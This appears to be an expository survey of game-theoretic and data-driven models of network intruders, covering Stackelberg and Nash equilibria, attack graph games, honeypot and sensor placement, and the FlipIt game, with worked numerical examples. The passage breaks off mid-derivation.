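# Game-theoretic and learned models of attackers in network intrusion

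## Two ways to model an intruder

A network intrusion begins when someone gains access to an organisation's computers without permission, and it usually continues with a search for something worth stealing, altering or destroying. Defenders usually see only traces of this, such as an odd login or a warning from a security product, and have to guess what the intruder will do next. Researchers have two main ways to make that guess systematic. One is game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. The analyst writes down what the attacker and defender can each do and what each wants, then calculates how both should act. The other is to fit a statistical model to records of past attacks.

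Games between attackers and defenders are older than computer networks. In *A Review of Attacker-Defender Games and Cyber Security*, Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang (2024) treat cyber security games as a short and narrow part of that history, and they regard incomplete information in these games as inevitable. A game requires assumptions about an attacker who conceals their aims. Learned models also suffer from incomplete information, because they need records of attackers who try to leave none.

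### The course of an intrusion

Suppose a manufacturer keeps valuable design files on a server, and an outsider wants them. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides such an attack into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. In the survey stage, the attacker reads staff profiles on social media and scans the company's network for exposed services. Delivery might be an email with an infected attachment. The breach happens when an employee opens the attachment and the malicious code exploits a flaw, which gives the attacker control of one ordinary computer.

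The design files are not on that computer, so the attacker uses the employee's access rights to reach other machines (called lateral movement) and looks for an administrator's account, because an administrator can control many machines at once. The attacker then uses that account to reach the server, copies the files, and either erases the evidence or leaves a way back in. If any step fails, a persistent attacker tries another route.

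Analysts who need more detail commonly use two frameworks. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain splits an attack into seven steps. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, is much more detailed. MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations", meaning that methods are added after someone has seen an attacker use them. The catalogue separates tactics, which are an attacker's goals at a given moment, from techniques, which are the means of achieving them. The October 2026 version for company networks lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 178 known attacker groups (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

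*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the incidents Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder spent 14 days in a network before detection. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

Before and during that time, the defender repeatedly faces the same few decisions. The company must choose which machines and connections to monitor, since sensors cost money and produce false alarms. It must also choose which of the day's alerts are worth hours of an analyst's time. Staff have to divide their time between patching known flaws and setting up honeypots, which are decoy machines that exist only to attract intruders. The defender must also decide when to wipe and reinstall a machine, which expels any intruder there but wastes effort and interrupts work if there was none. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024), a survey of 80 papers, includes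 games about each of these choices.

### The contest as a game

A game has players, here usually one attacker and one defender, and each player has a set of actions. A payoff function, which many papers call a utility function, assigns each player a number for each outcome. For the attacker, that number has to reflect the value of a success, the loss from a failure and the effort involved.

Collins and colleagues reproduce a small example from early work on intrusion detection. The defender either raises an alarm or does nothing, and the attacker either attacks or waits. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

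| | Attacker attacks | Attacker waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender raises alarm** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **Defender does nothing** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the strategy that gives the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If the attacker attacks, the defender's best response is to raise the alarm. But if the defender always raises the alarm, the attacker does better to wait. If the attacker waits, the defender does better not to raise the alarm, and then the attacker does better to attack again. No pair of fixed actions is therefore stable. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same cycle in a network with two routes to two targets and a single sensor, where the attacker always takes the route without the sensor.

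Each player can instead use a mixed strategy, choosing among actions with fixed probabilities. If the defender raises the alarm with probability p, attacking earns the attacker 5(1 − p) − p, or 5 − 6p, on average, and waiting earns 0, so the attacker is indifferent when p = 5/6. If the attacker attacks with probability q, the defender loses 5q on average by doing nothing and 1 by raising the alarm, so the defender is indifferent when q = 1/5. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The defender's expected payoff is −1.

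The Nash calculation assumes that neither side sees the other's choice in advance. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker sees it and best-responds. What the attacker sees matters, and Lin and colleagues treat an attacker who observes where the sensors are separately from one who knows only the probabilities behind their placement. Being observed can help the defender if the attacker believes the commitment. In the alarm game, visibly committing to an alarm rate just above 5/6 makes waiting the attacker's better choice. The defender then loses only from false alarms, about 0.83 on average instead of 1.

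Some analysts avoid asking what the attacker wants by assuming a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses, so the defender's payoffs determine the attacker's. The alarm game is not zero-sum, because both players lose 1 when the defender catches an attack. In any game, a defender can also play the maximin strategy, which has the best worst-case payoff, without knowing the attacker's payoffs. In the alarm game, this means raising the alarm every time, for a guaranteed payoff of −1.

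### Payoffs are not values

Real intrusions have many steps, so researchers often use a stochastic game. It adds a state, for example a list of the machines the intruder controls, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next after both players act. Each step brings an immediate payoff. The value function is something else: the total future payoff a player expects from a given state onward. With r<sub>t</sub> for the payoff at step t, and a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 that makes later payoffs count for less, the value of state s is

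V(s) = E[r<sub>0</sub> + δr<sub>1</sub> + δ²r<sub>2</sub> + … | the game starts in s].

If the manufacturer's design files are worth 100 to the attacker and nothing else is worth anything, an employee's laptop has a payoff of 0. But if the attacker has a 20% chance of getting from the laptop to the files, holding the laptop has a value of 20, ignoring effort and delay. An administrator's account with a 50% chance has a value of 50. If the defender adds a sensor that reduces the chance from the laptop to 5%, the laptop's value falls to 5, although the attacker's payoffs are unchanged.

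The literature often blurs this distinction. "Utility", "reward" and "value" can all refer to either quantity, and the everyday phrase "what the attacker values" means the payoff function. The "value" of a zero-sum game is a third quantity, the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In practice, it is risky to infer preferences from behaviour. Intruders who always head for administrator accounts may want them only as a route to something else, and they will change targets when the route changes.

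### Models fitted to records

A learned model of attacker behaviour has parameters that researchers fit to observed attacks. The simplest kind counts how often each action occurred in the past. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) describes one from 1951 called fictitious play. Someone who has watched an opponent play rock, scissors, paper, rock, paper estimates the probabilities as 0.4 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.2 for scissors, then plays the best response, which is paper. A model of intruders can work similarly. If 120 of 200 recorded intruders who took over a workstation tried to steal passwords next, the model gives that step a probability of 60%. More elaborate models also estimate probabilities from records, but they use longer histories and more detail about the network.

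*Learning About the Adversary* (Nadeem, Verwer and Yang, 2023) contrasts data-driven models with those that experts build by hand, such as the traditional attack graph, a map of the steps by which an intruder could move from an entry point to a target. Experts draw the graph from known vulnerabilities, which takes a lot of work and leaves out vulnerabilities nobody has found yet. Data-driven models can update themselves with less work. Their data includes alerts from intrusion detection systems, network traffic, audit logs of logins and file access, and reports that organisations share. Security companies can also pool telemetry, the records that their products and sensors collect from the machines they monitor, across many customers.

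Each of these sources has gaps. Nadeem and colleagues point out that a model built from alerts cannot include actions that raised no alert. A honeypot keeps detailed records, but only of the attackers it deceived. Routers and other devices at the edge of a network often have no standard monitoring software, and Kutscher reports that some espionage groups choose them for that reason. Intruders using one such backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruders got in was gone by the time anyone looked. These gaps are worse than random data loss because the most skilful attackers are the most likely to be missing.

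Researchers also have to choose whether to model malware or human intruders. Malware behaves much more regularly than people do, so detecting a program's evenly timed network requests is easier than modeling how long a human intruder will take over a task. ATT&CK provides a common set of labels for both, but Nadeem and colleagues warn that its techniques do not map easily onto network alerts.

### Forecasts, worst cases and decisions

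People who disagree about these models are sometimes answering different questions. One question is what attackers will probably do, and records of past attacks are direct evidence about that. Another is what the worst attacker could do, which depends on capabilities that a long record of clumsy attacks reveals little about. A third is what the defender should do, which depends on the defender's own payoffs as well as the attacker's behavior, since an accurate forecast alone does not determine whether an alarm is worth raising.

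Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, keep the forecast and the decision apart explicitly. Their defender first assigns a probability π(a) to each attacker action a, then chooses the defence d that maximises

Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) · ψ(d, a),

where ψ(d, a) is the defender's expected payoff from that pair of actions. In the alarm game, a defender who puts the chance of an attack at 10% expects to lose 0.5 by doing nothing and 1 by raising the alarm, and so does nothing. At 30% the alarm is the better choice. The probabilities can come from past data or from expert opinion. They can also come from working through the attacker's own decision many times with different guesses about the attacker's payoffs. The defender may be unsure how the attacker decides at all, and Banks and colleagues count that as a separate uncertainty from not knowing the attacker's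 payoffs or how a given attack will turn out.

The weakness of this approach is that a forecast that was right about the past can become wrong once the defender acts on it. In the same example, if the 10% forecast leads the defender to switch off the alarm for good, an attacker who notices will attack every time. Equilibrium strategies are meant to deal with this problem, but Banks and colleagues object that they are often pessimistic and expensive, because many opponents are less ruthless and less calculating than those in the theory.

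An equilibrium can be used to answer two of these questions, one as a prediction and the other as a prescription. As a prediction, it describes where players settle after adapting to each other for some time. This use requires much less information, because nobody has to compute the equilibrium and each player only has to notice which of its actions work well. As a prescription, it is a strategy that the defender computes in advance and then deploys. Collins and colleagues stress that cyber security needs the second use, and that computing most kinds of equilibrium requires knowing the whole game: who the players are, what each can do and what each outcome is worth to them.

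The alarm rate of 5/6 illustrates how demanding this is, because it depends only on the attacker's payoffs. If a successful attack were worth 1 to the attacker instead of 5, the equilibrium rate would be 1/2. If the defender wrongly assumes a value of 1 and uses the lower rate, the actual attacker gains an average of 2 per attack and so attacks every time. The defender's expected payoff then drops from −1 to −3.

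Even when everyone knows the game perfectly, the equilibrium may be of limited use as advice. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Its exploitability, the amount a player could gain by deviating from it, is zero, but it only breaks even against a beginner who always plays rock. Shoham and colleagues note that equilibrium players never win rock-paper-scissors tournaments. The winner among 495 entrants in Toronto in 2005 credited reading the opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues do think equilibria are more instructive when a game is simpler and repeated for longer, and they cite poker as a complex game in which approximate equilibria helped. Intrusions are complex, and a defender may never face the same opponent twice.

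### Mass and targeted attackers

How to model an intruder depends largely on which attacker the defender has in mind. Mass attackers (the NCSC calls their attacks un-targeted) go after as many devices or users as possible and do not care whose they are. They send bulk phishing emails or scan large parts of the internet. A targeted attacker has singled out one organisation and may spend months preparing.

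Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, distinguishes scalable from non-scalable attacks by how their cost grows. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost. The cost of a non-scalable attack grows in proportion to the number of victims, as it does when someone has to research each of them. A criminal who wants money also needs the average gain, counting failed attempts, to exceed the average cost, which rules out many attacks that would work technically. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts, the criminal must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile victims than among everyone else. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the dogs' names for a million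 users would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

Herley uses this to argue against planning for the worst case everywhere. The traditional rule is that a defender must block every possible attack, because a sufficiently motivated attacker will try them all. With two billion internet users, even two million attackers would leave a thousand users for each, so most people cannot be facing such an opponent. The argument is convincing for ordinary users and for crime that has to make a profit, but it does not show that the manufacturer with the design files is safe. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that targeted attackers need victims whose value is visible and far above average. A company known for its designs fits that description, and a foreign intelligence service attacking it would not need to make a profit.

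The distinction also affects the choice of model. Mass attackers leave thousands of similar records, which suits learning. Targeted attackers leave few, and they have time to study the defences, which is closer to what a Stackelberg game assumes. Defenders may not be able to tell from the first alert which kind of attacker they face. The NCSC notes that attackers of every level tend to begin with the same freely available tools. Some criminal groups also gain a foothold by indiscriminate means, such as malicious advertisements, and pass it to another group that carries out the ransomware attack. Kutscher puts the median time for that hand-off at more than 8 hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025.

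AI may further weaken the distinction between the two models, which depends on research into each victim being expensive. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argued that language models would let criminals tailor attacks to individual victims, for instance by setting a ransom according to what is on each device. It showed that such attacks were already practical, though some still cost too much to run widely. As these costs fall, more organisations that used to face only mass attacks will have to plan for an intruder who has studied them.

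## Solving a game in which the defender commits first

Game theory is most useful against an intruder who studies the defences before choosing how to attack. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2016) point out in *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games* that a security measure may work well at first and then lose its effect as attackers adjust to it. In a game-theoretic model, the modeller accounts for that reaction by working out the attacker's best response to each defence before recommending one.

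Advocates also want a defence that still works after the attacker has found out about it. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle: a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Collins and colleagues see the same principle in Stackelberg games, where the attacker gets information about the defence before moving. If the defender uses a mixed strategy, the attacker may learn that the company inspects a server on 30% of days, but the random draw that picks the days stays secret, as the key does in a cipher.

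A defender can also solve a game before anyone has recorded an attack. Liu, Zang and Yu (2005), in *Incentive-Based Modeling and Inference of Attacker Intent, Objectives, and Strategies*, argued that a defender can infer which strategies are more likely before such an attack happens, using a description of the system and its protections together with the attacker's incentives and costs. They contrasted this with alert correlation, which groups alerts into a likely attack scenario. When many different actions could follow a suspicious one, the defender cannot use correlation to predict which will come next, and waiting for more evidence gives the intruder time to do damage. Liu and colleagues treat every motive, including profit, terror and showing off, as an incentive that the attacker maximises. In their main example, attackers flood websites with traffic, and one measure of the attackers'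 gain is the share of the incoming link that the flood occupies. The method is very general because "incentive" can mean almost anything, but the modeller still has to put a number on it.

Researchers had built several smaller intrusion games by then. In 2003, Tansu Alpcan and Tamer Başar modelled an attacker facing a network of sensors as a two-player, non-zero-sum game and derived formulas for the Nash equilibria of parts of it. Their 2004 paper, *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Intrusion Detection in Access Control Systems*, which Hammar (2021) outlines under the same title, has one model with a finite tree of moves and another with a continuous range of choices.

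The clearest cases of organisations using such games come from physical security. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two programs that solve Stackelberg games: ARMOR, which helps police at Los Angeles airport place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and IRIS, which helps the US Federal Air Marshals assign officers to flights. Collins and colleagues knew of hardly any practical use in cyber security.

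### The alarm game with and without commitment

In the Nash equilibrium of the alarm game, the defender raises the alarm 5/6 of the time and the attacker attacks 1/5 of the time. Both rates follow a general rule. Write g for the attacker's gain from an undetected attack (here 5) and c for the penalty if the defender catches it (here 1). The attacker is indifferent when the alarm probability is

p = g/(g + c).

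The attacker's rate comes from the defender's payoffs in the same way. It is the defender's loss from an alarm (1) divided by the loss from a missed attack (5).

Each player's probabilities therefore depend only on the other player's payoffs. If the defender lost 500 instead of 5 from a missed attack, the defender would still raise the alarm 5/6 of the time, but the attacker would attack once in 500 opportunities instead of once in 5. A larger penalty for attackers who are caught lets the defender raise fewer alarms. If that penalty rose from 1 to 5, the alarm rate would fall to 1/2.

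Now suppose that the defender announces p, the attacker believes it, and the attacker then chooses.

| Alarm probability | Attacker's payoff from attacking | Attacker's response | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Attack | −5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | Attack | −3 |
| Just under 5/6 | Just above 0 | Attack | About −1.67 |
| 5/6 | 0 | Indifferent | −1.67 or −0.83 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | Wait | −0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | Wait | −1 |

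Up to 5/6, more alarms help the defender because they catch more attacks. Above 5/6 there are no attacks to catch, so extra alarms are wasted. If an indifferent attacker waits, the defender's best commitment is exactly 5/6, which gives the defender a payoff of −5/6.

The defender plays the same strategy as in the Nash equilibrium, so all of the improvement comes from the attacker's behaviour. Without commitment, the defender loses 5/6 on alarms and another 1/6 on missed attacks (a 1/6 chance of no alarm, times a 1/5 chance of an attack, times 5). With commitment, the attacker never attacks, so the defender loses only the 5/6 on alarms.

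Korzhyk and colleagues explain that an indifferent attacker is assumed to do what the defender prefers so that the optimum is well defined. The defender can usually get almost the same result without this assumption by changing the strategy slightly, here by raising the alarm just over 5/6 of the time. If the defender instead assumes that an indifferent attacker will attack, there is no best alarm rate, since any rate above 5/6 is worse than a slightly lower one that is still above 5/6.

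But the defender must keep each random draw secret. An attacker who could see the day's decision would attack only on days without an alarm, and the defender's payoff at 5/6 would be −1.67, which is worse than raising the alarm every day. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that randomising cannot beat the best fixed defence if the attacker sees the draw before acting.

### One linear program per response

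For a formal definition, let x be the defender's mixed strategy, with probability x<sub>d</sub> on each action d. Let U<sub>D</sub>(x, a) and U<sub>A</sub>(x, a) be the expected payoffs of the defender and the attacker when the attacker takes action a. The attacker's best responses to x are

BR(x) = { a : U<sub>A</sub>(x, a) ≥ U<sub>A</sub>(x, a′) for every a′ }.

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair (x\*, a\*) that maximises U<sub>D</sub>(x, a) over all mixed strategies x and all a in BR(x). It is called "strong" because the attacker breaks ties between best responses in the defender's favour.

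This is awkward to maximise directly, because the defender's payoff jumps whenever a small change in x changes the attacker's response. Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, describe the standard way around the problem. The modeller picks one attacker action a, and finds the best defender strategy among those that make a a best response:

maximise Σ<sub>d</sub> x<sub>d</sub> U<sub>D</sub>(d, a)

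subject to Σ<sub>d</sub> x<sub>d</sub> U<sub>A</sub>(d, a) ≥ Σ<sub>d</sub> x<sub>d</sub> U<sub>A</sub>(d, a′) for every a′,

with the x<sub>d</sub> non-negative and summing to 1.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The modeller solves one for each attacker action and keeps the solution with the highest defender payoff. This covers every defender strategy, since each one, paired with a best response to it, satisfies the constraints of one of the programs. Conitzer and Korzhyk also show how to merge the programs into one larger program.

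Solving the alarm game takes two linear programs, one for each attacker action. For "attack", the defender maximises −5 + 4p subject to 5 − 6p ≥ 0, which gives p = 5/6 and a payoff of −5/3. For "wait", the defender maximises −p subject to 5 − 6p ≤ 0, which gives the same p and a payoff of −5/6. The second payoff is higher, so in equilibrium the defender alarms with probability 5/6 and the attacker waits.

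The method is fast if the modeller can list every action, but in a network that is rarely possible. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten sensors on 100 connections, and the number of attack routes can grow just as quickly. Most research on network games therefore looks for ways to avoid listing every action. Uncertainty about the attacker also makes the problem harder. Korzhyk and colleagues note that when the defender faces several possible types of attacker with different payoffs, the problem is NP-hard even with every action listed, meaning that no known algorithm solves all cases in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

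### Games on attack graphs

Attack graphs offer one way to do this. *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games* (Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, 2015) introduced a version in which the graph connects facts, such as "the attacker has access to the network", with actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must already be true, and effects, which are facts that become true if it succeeds. It also has a success probability and a cost that the attacker incurs whether or not it succeeds. Some facts bring the attacker a payoff. Existing software builds the graph from network scans, and modellers can estimate the costs and probabilities from public severity scores for known vulnerabilities. They can therefore specify much of the game without attack records, although the payoffs still depend on someone's judgement.

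In their small example, the attacker wants a database worth 1,000 and gains 100 just for getting into the network. The attacker can get in with a malicious email (23% chance of success, cost 2) or an exploit against the firewall (27%, cost 5). Once inside, the attacker can try a remote exploit on the database (45%, cost 5), or prepare a list of likely passwords (cost 11) and then try them (21%, cost 9).

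The attacker's best plan comes from working backwards:

- Trying the passwords has a value of 0.21 × 1,000 − 9 = 201, or 190 after paying for the list.
- The remote exploit, with passwords as the fallback, has a value of 0.45 × 1,000 + 0.55 × 190 − 5, or about 550.
- Getting in is therefore worth about 650 in total, and the firewall exploit alone has a value of 0.27 × 650 − 5 = 170.5.
- Sending the email first, with the firewall exploit as the fallback, has a value of 0.23 × 650 + 0.77 × 170.5 − 2, or about 279.

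The attacker's optimal plan begins with the email and includes an instruction for every possible failure. The defender needs these instructions, not just a list of steps, to know where the attacker will go when something fails.

The defender moves first by adding honeypots that copy real machines. The attacker knows how many copies of each type there are but cannot tell them from the originals, and touching one ends the attack. If the network has one real database and the defender adds one copy, the attacker has a 50% chance of choosing the copy. With the figures above, and no penalty beyond the end of the attack, the value of the attacker's best plan drops from 279 to about 157. The defender repeats this calculation for every allowed combination of honeypots and chooses the one that minimizes expected losses plus honeypot costs. In this version, the defender chooses a fixed set of honeypots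 rather than a mixed strategy.

Finding the attacker's optimal plan is NP-hard. Durkota and colleagues treat it as a Markov decision process, which is like a stochastic game with only one player. They save time by storing the states they have already solved and discarding plans that cannot be optimal. One of their rules is that if two actions have the same effect, the attacker should first try the one with the higher chance of success per unit of cost, so the email comes before the firewall exploit. This rule can fail when an action might touch a honeypot, so they do not apply it there. Their algorithm found the best plan for one graph with 41 actions in under a second, while a general-purpose planner took almost an hour. The algorithm took nearly seven minutes on a graph with 36 actions but a more complicated layout.

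They then solved the full game for a typical small-business network with six to eight types of machine and up to 20 honeypots. Solving time grew exponentially with the number of machine types and the number of honeypots. In the seven-type network, with each honeypot costing 2% of the worth of the machine it copied, the best choice was six honeypots, and placing honeypots at random roughly doubled the defender's losses. A defender limited to one honeypot did best to copy the server, even though the database was worth twice as much, because the server was a bottleneck on the way to the database. This is useful advice that a defender might not reach by intuition. But random placement is a weak baseline, and the comparison assumes that the attacker plans exactly as modelled. The placements did remain effective under moderate errors in the payoffs and probabilities.

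The 2016 case studies add an attacker who is unsure what the real network looks like, which gives the defender a reason to randomise. The main example is a simplified television company network from a Swedish defence exercise, with 61 actions and 102 facts. The attacker knows that two machines from a longer list are present, but not which two. A defender with three honeypots does best by placing one set with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.25. One of the real machines, adtv, is an attractive target. Because the defender would often add a fake adtv to a network that lacked a real one, an attacker who sees a single adtv should put the probability that it is a honeypot at 0.65. The attacker therefore leaves it alone as "too good to be true", although in this network it is real. The defence works only if the attacker reasons through all the networks that might have existed, which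 is a demanding assumption.

Exact solutions to games like this soon require too much computation, so the same group turned to approximate ones in *Approximate Solutions for Attack Graph Games with Imperfect Information*. Other researchers have handled larger networks by simplifying the game. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) replaces numerical payoffs with a true-or-false outcome. It reports analysing about 53 vulnerabilities in under a second, compared with one to 1,000 seconds for Durkota and colleagues' method on eight types. In *Attack Graph Obfuscation*, Polad, Puzis and Shapira (2019) worked with a real company network and added fake vulnerabilities instead of fake machines. Their attacker always takes the path that appears to require the least effort, discovers a fake only when an exploit fails, and then plans again. The fakes forced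 this attacker to spend considerably more time and effort.

The largest graphs come from Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in company networks. *Catch Me if You Can* (2023) places honeypots on Active Directory graphs, which typically have hundreds of thousands of nodes and edges. It considers a simple attacker who cannot recognise honeypots and a competent one who can. The graphs change constantly as staff log in and permissions change, and a placement that was optimal for one snapshot performed poorly afterwards, so the paper optimises over several representative snapshots. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) proves that, even against the simple attacker, optimal placement is NP-hard once the longest of the shortest attack paths has at least seven steps. Working with graphs this large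 therefore requires a simpler model of the attacker. An attacker who just follows a shortest path is much easier to compute than one with a fallback for every failure, but is less like the careful opponent that the game was supposed to represent.

### Placing sensors with limited resources

In an August 2026 paper, Lin and colleagues model intruders moving through a physical site as a graph whose edges are corridors. The problem resembles lateral movement in a computer network, where an intruder also looks for a route past sensors to something valuable. The defender can put one sensor on each corridor, choosing among types that differ in detection rate, false alarms and cost, and can process the data locally or on a shared server. The defender must stay within a budget, the server's capacity and a limit on the overall chance of a false alarm.

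The attacker can go after several targets at once, with one route to each. The chance of completing a route r undetected is

q<sub>r</sub> = Π<sub>e in r</sub> (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

where p<sub>e</sub> is the chance of detection on corridor e. Each player has one payoff for a detected attack and another for an undetected attack on each target, and the two players may value the same target differently.

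How hard the game is to solve depends on what the attacker can see. If the attacker can see the sensors, its problem is easy. Giving each corridor a length of −log(1 − p<sub>e</sub>) turns the product into a sum, so the safest route is the shortest one, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can find. The attacker then attacks every target whose best route has a positive expected payoff.

If the attacker knows only the probabilities of different sensor arrangements, this shortcut fails. Suppose a route has two junctions, each offering a left and a right corridor, and the defender tosses a coin to decide whether to put perfect sensors on both left corridors or both right ones. An intruder who goes left twice gets through half the time, while one who goes left and then right is always caught. Each corridor has a sensor half the time, so treating the corridors as independent would wrongly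 give every route a one-in-four chance of success. No fixed set of corridor lengths can represent this, and Lin and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's best route is NP-hard in general.

The game always has a mixed Nash equilibrium, and it has a strong Stackelberg equilibrium whether the attacker sees the sensors or only the probabilities. If the attacker sees only the probabilities and breaks ties against the defender, the defender may have no optimal strategy, for the same reason as in the alarm game. Finding the defender's best arrangement of sensors is NP-hard even when there is only one type of sensor, which never fails, and the only constraint is how many the defender can install.

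They therefore use heuristics, methods that usually find good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. The first, RADAR, starts with the strongest sensor on every corridor, which normally exceeds the resource limits. It downgrades sensors step by step, choosing changes that free up the most overused resources for the least loss of protection, and then tries upgrades and swaps until none of them helps. The second, RGR, handles mixed strategies. It solves a game with only a few actions for each side, searches for new actions that would improve the result, adds them and solves the game again.

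The tests used artificial networks with four to eight locations, small enough to check every arrangement. Across 3,500 cases, RADAR found the exact optimum 47% of the time, and its average shortfall was 3.6% of the range of possible defender payoffs. A simpler method that started with no sensors and kept adding the most useful one fell short by 43%. RADAR's worst shortfall was 48%, so its result at a particular site could be far worse than its average. RGR's payoffs differed from those of the fully solved games by less than 0.5% on average, for both Nash and Stackelberg play.

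No exact solution was available for comparison on networks of nine and ten locations. The Nash version of RGR failed to finish 13 times in one group of 100. These are good results for approximating a hard calculation, but the networks were far smaller than a company's. The results show how close the heuristics come to solving a given game, but not whether real intruders play that game.

### When Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide

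A defender often cannot tell whether the attacker has observed its defences. Anyone who drives past can see a police checkpoint, but the probability that a company investigates a given alert is much harder to observe. Korzhyk and colleagues ask which strategy a defender should use under this uncertainty.

Under the usual tie-breaking rule, an equilibrium with commitment is never worse for the defender than a Nash equilibrium. The defender can always commit to the Nash strategy, and the attacker will then choose a best response that is at least as good for the defender as before. This argument assumes that the attacker observes the commitment, however. If not, the Stackelberg strategy can be a mistake, as in this example from Korzhyk and colleagues, with the defender's payoff first:

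| | Attacker plays c | Attacker plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender plays a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Defender plays b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Action a earns the defender 1 more than action b, whatever the attacker does. Without commitment, the defender therefore plays a, the attacker plays c, and the defender gets 1. A defender who can commit should play a and b half the time each, because this makes d a best response for the attacker and gives the defender 2.5. But if the attacker has not seen the commitment, playing b half the time only lowers the defender's payoff.

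The conflict does not arise in many security games where the attacker chooses one target and protecting a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that every Stackelberg strategy in these games is also a Nash strategy if any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The patrols at Los Angeles airport meet this condition because each covers a single target. Air marshals may not, because an officer who flies out also has to fly back. When the condition holds, the defender can play the Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The alarm game has a different structure but shares this property, since the alarm rate is 5/6 in both solutions.

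The Stackelberg approach also requires the attacker to know less. An attacker who has seen the defender's strategy can respond to it without knowing the defender's payoffs, whereas an attacker in the Nash model needs to know those payoffs to work out what the defender will do. The defender still needs to know the attacker's payoffs to compute a Stackelberg strategy.

The result is less reassuring for computer networks because an intruder can attack several targets. In games that Korzhyk and colleagues generated at random, the two strategies almost never differed when the flexibility condition was broken, but they differed in a relatively large number of games when the attacker could hit multiple targets. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can reach many machines at once, so this exception may be common in practice.

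Lin and colleagues, whose attacker can also choose several targets, identify a case where each player still gets the same payoff whether the defender commits first or both move simultaneously. The defender's loss from an undetected attack must be a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain, and the defender's gain from a detected attack must be the same multiple of the attacker's loss, with that multiple applying at every target. A ransom payment might come close to the first requirement, since the victim loses roughly what the criminal receives. Stolen design files might not, because they can be worth much more or much less to their owner than to the thief.

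## Solving games in which the intrusion is hidden and unfolds over time

In the attack graph games, the defender places honeypots once and does nothing more as the intruder works through the network. Real defenders keep making decisions for months, mostly without knowing whether anyone is inside. They sometimes wipe a clean machine or leave alone one that an intruder has held for weeks. A game that models this needs moves spread over time and players who cannot see each other's moves.

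Collins and colleagues find two main approaches in the research on persistent attackers. One models both sides fighting over a single system, to work out how often each should act. The other models an intrusion stage by stage. Both require the modeller to specify the whole game. When a network is too complicated for that, researchers compute strategies from a simulator instead.

### Fighting over one machine

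The best-known game of the first sort is *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), which came from researchers at MIT and the security company RSA after intruders had breached RSA. An attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can move at any time. The defender might move by reinstalling the server or resetting the password, and the attacker moves by compromising the resource again. Each move has a cost, always gives the mover control, and reveals who had control just before. Players see nothing between their own moves.

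Each player's payoff is the share of time they control the resource minus the cost of their moves. Both players know both move costs, which are measured in time. If time is in days, a cost of 0.1 means that one move cancels out the benefit of a tenth of a day of control.

Suppose both players move at regular intervals, the defender α<sub>0</sub> times a day at a cost of k<sub>0</sub> per move, and the attacker α<sub>1</sub> times a day at a cost of k<sub>1</sub>. Each starts at a random moment, so neither can predict exactly when the other will move. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the attacker moves at most once between two defender moves, and the probability of this is α<sub>1</sub>/α<sub>0</sub>. The attacker's move falls at a random point in the gap, so it brings control for half the gap on average. The attacker's share of the time is therefore α<sub>1</sub>/(2α<sub>0</sub>),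 and the payoffs are

Defender: 1 − α<sub>1</sub>/(2α<sub>0</sub>) − k<sub>0</sub>α<sub>0</sub>

Attacker: α<sub>1</sub>/(2α<sub>0</sub>) − k<sub>1</sub>α<sub>1</sub> = α<sub>1</sub>(1/(2α<sub>0</sub>) − k<sub>1</sub>).

Each attack brings 1/(2α<sub>0</sub>) days of control on average and costs k<sub>1</sub>. If the defender moves more than 1/(2k<sub>1</sub>) times a day, every attack makes a loss and the attacker should give up. But if the attacker gives up, the defender has no reason to keep paying for moves, so this is not an equilibrium. If the defender moves less often than 1/(2k<sub>1</sub>), every attack makes a profit and the attacker should speed up. An attacker who is slower than the defender has no reason to change pace only when

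α<sub>0</sub> = 1/(2k<sub>1</sub>).

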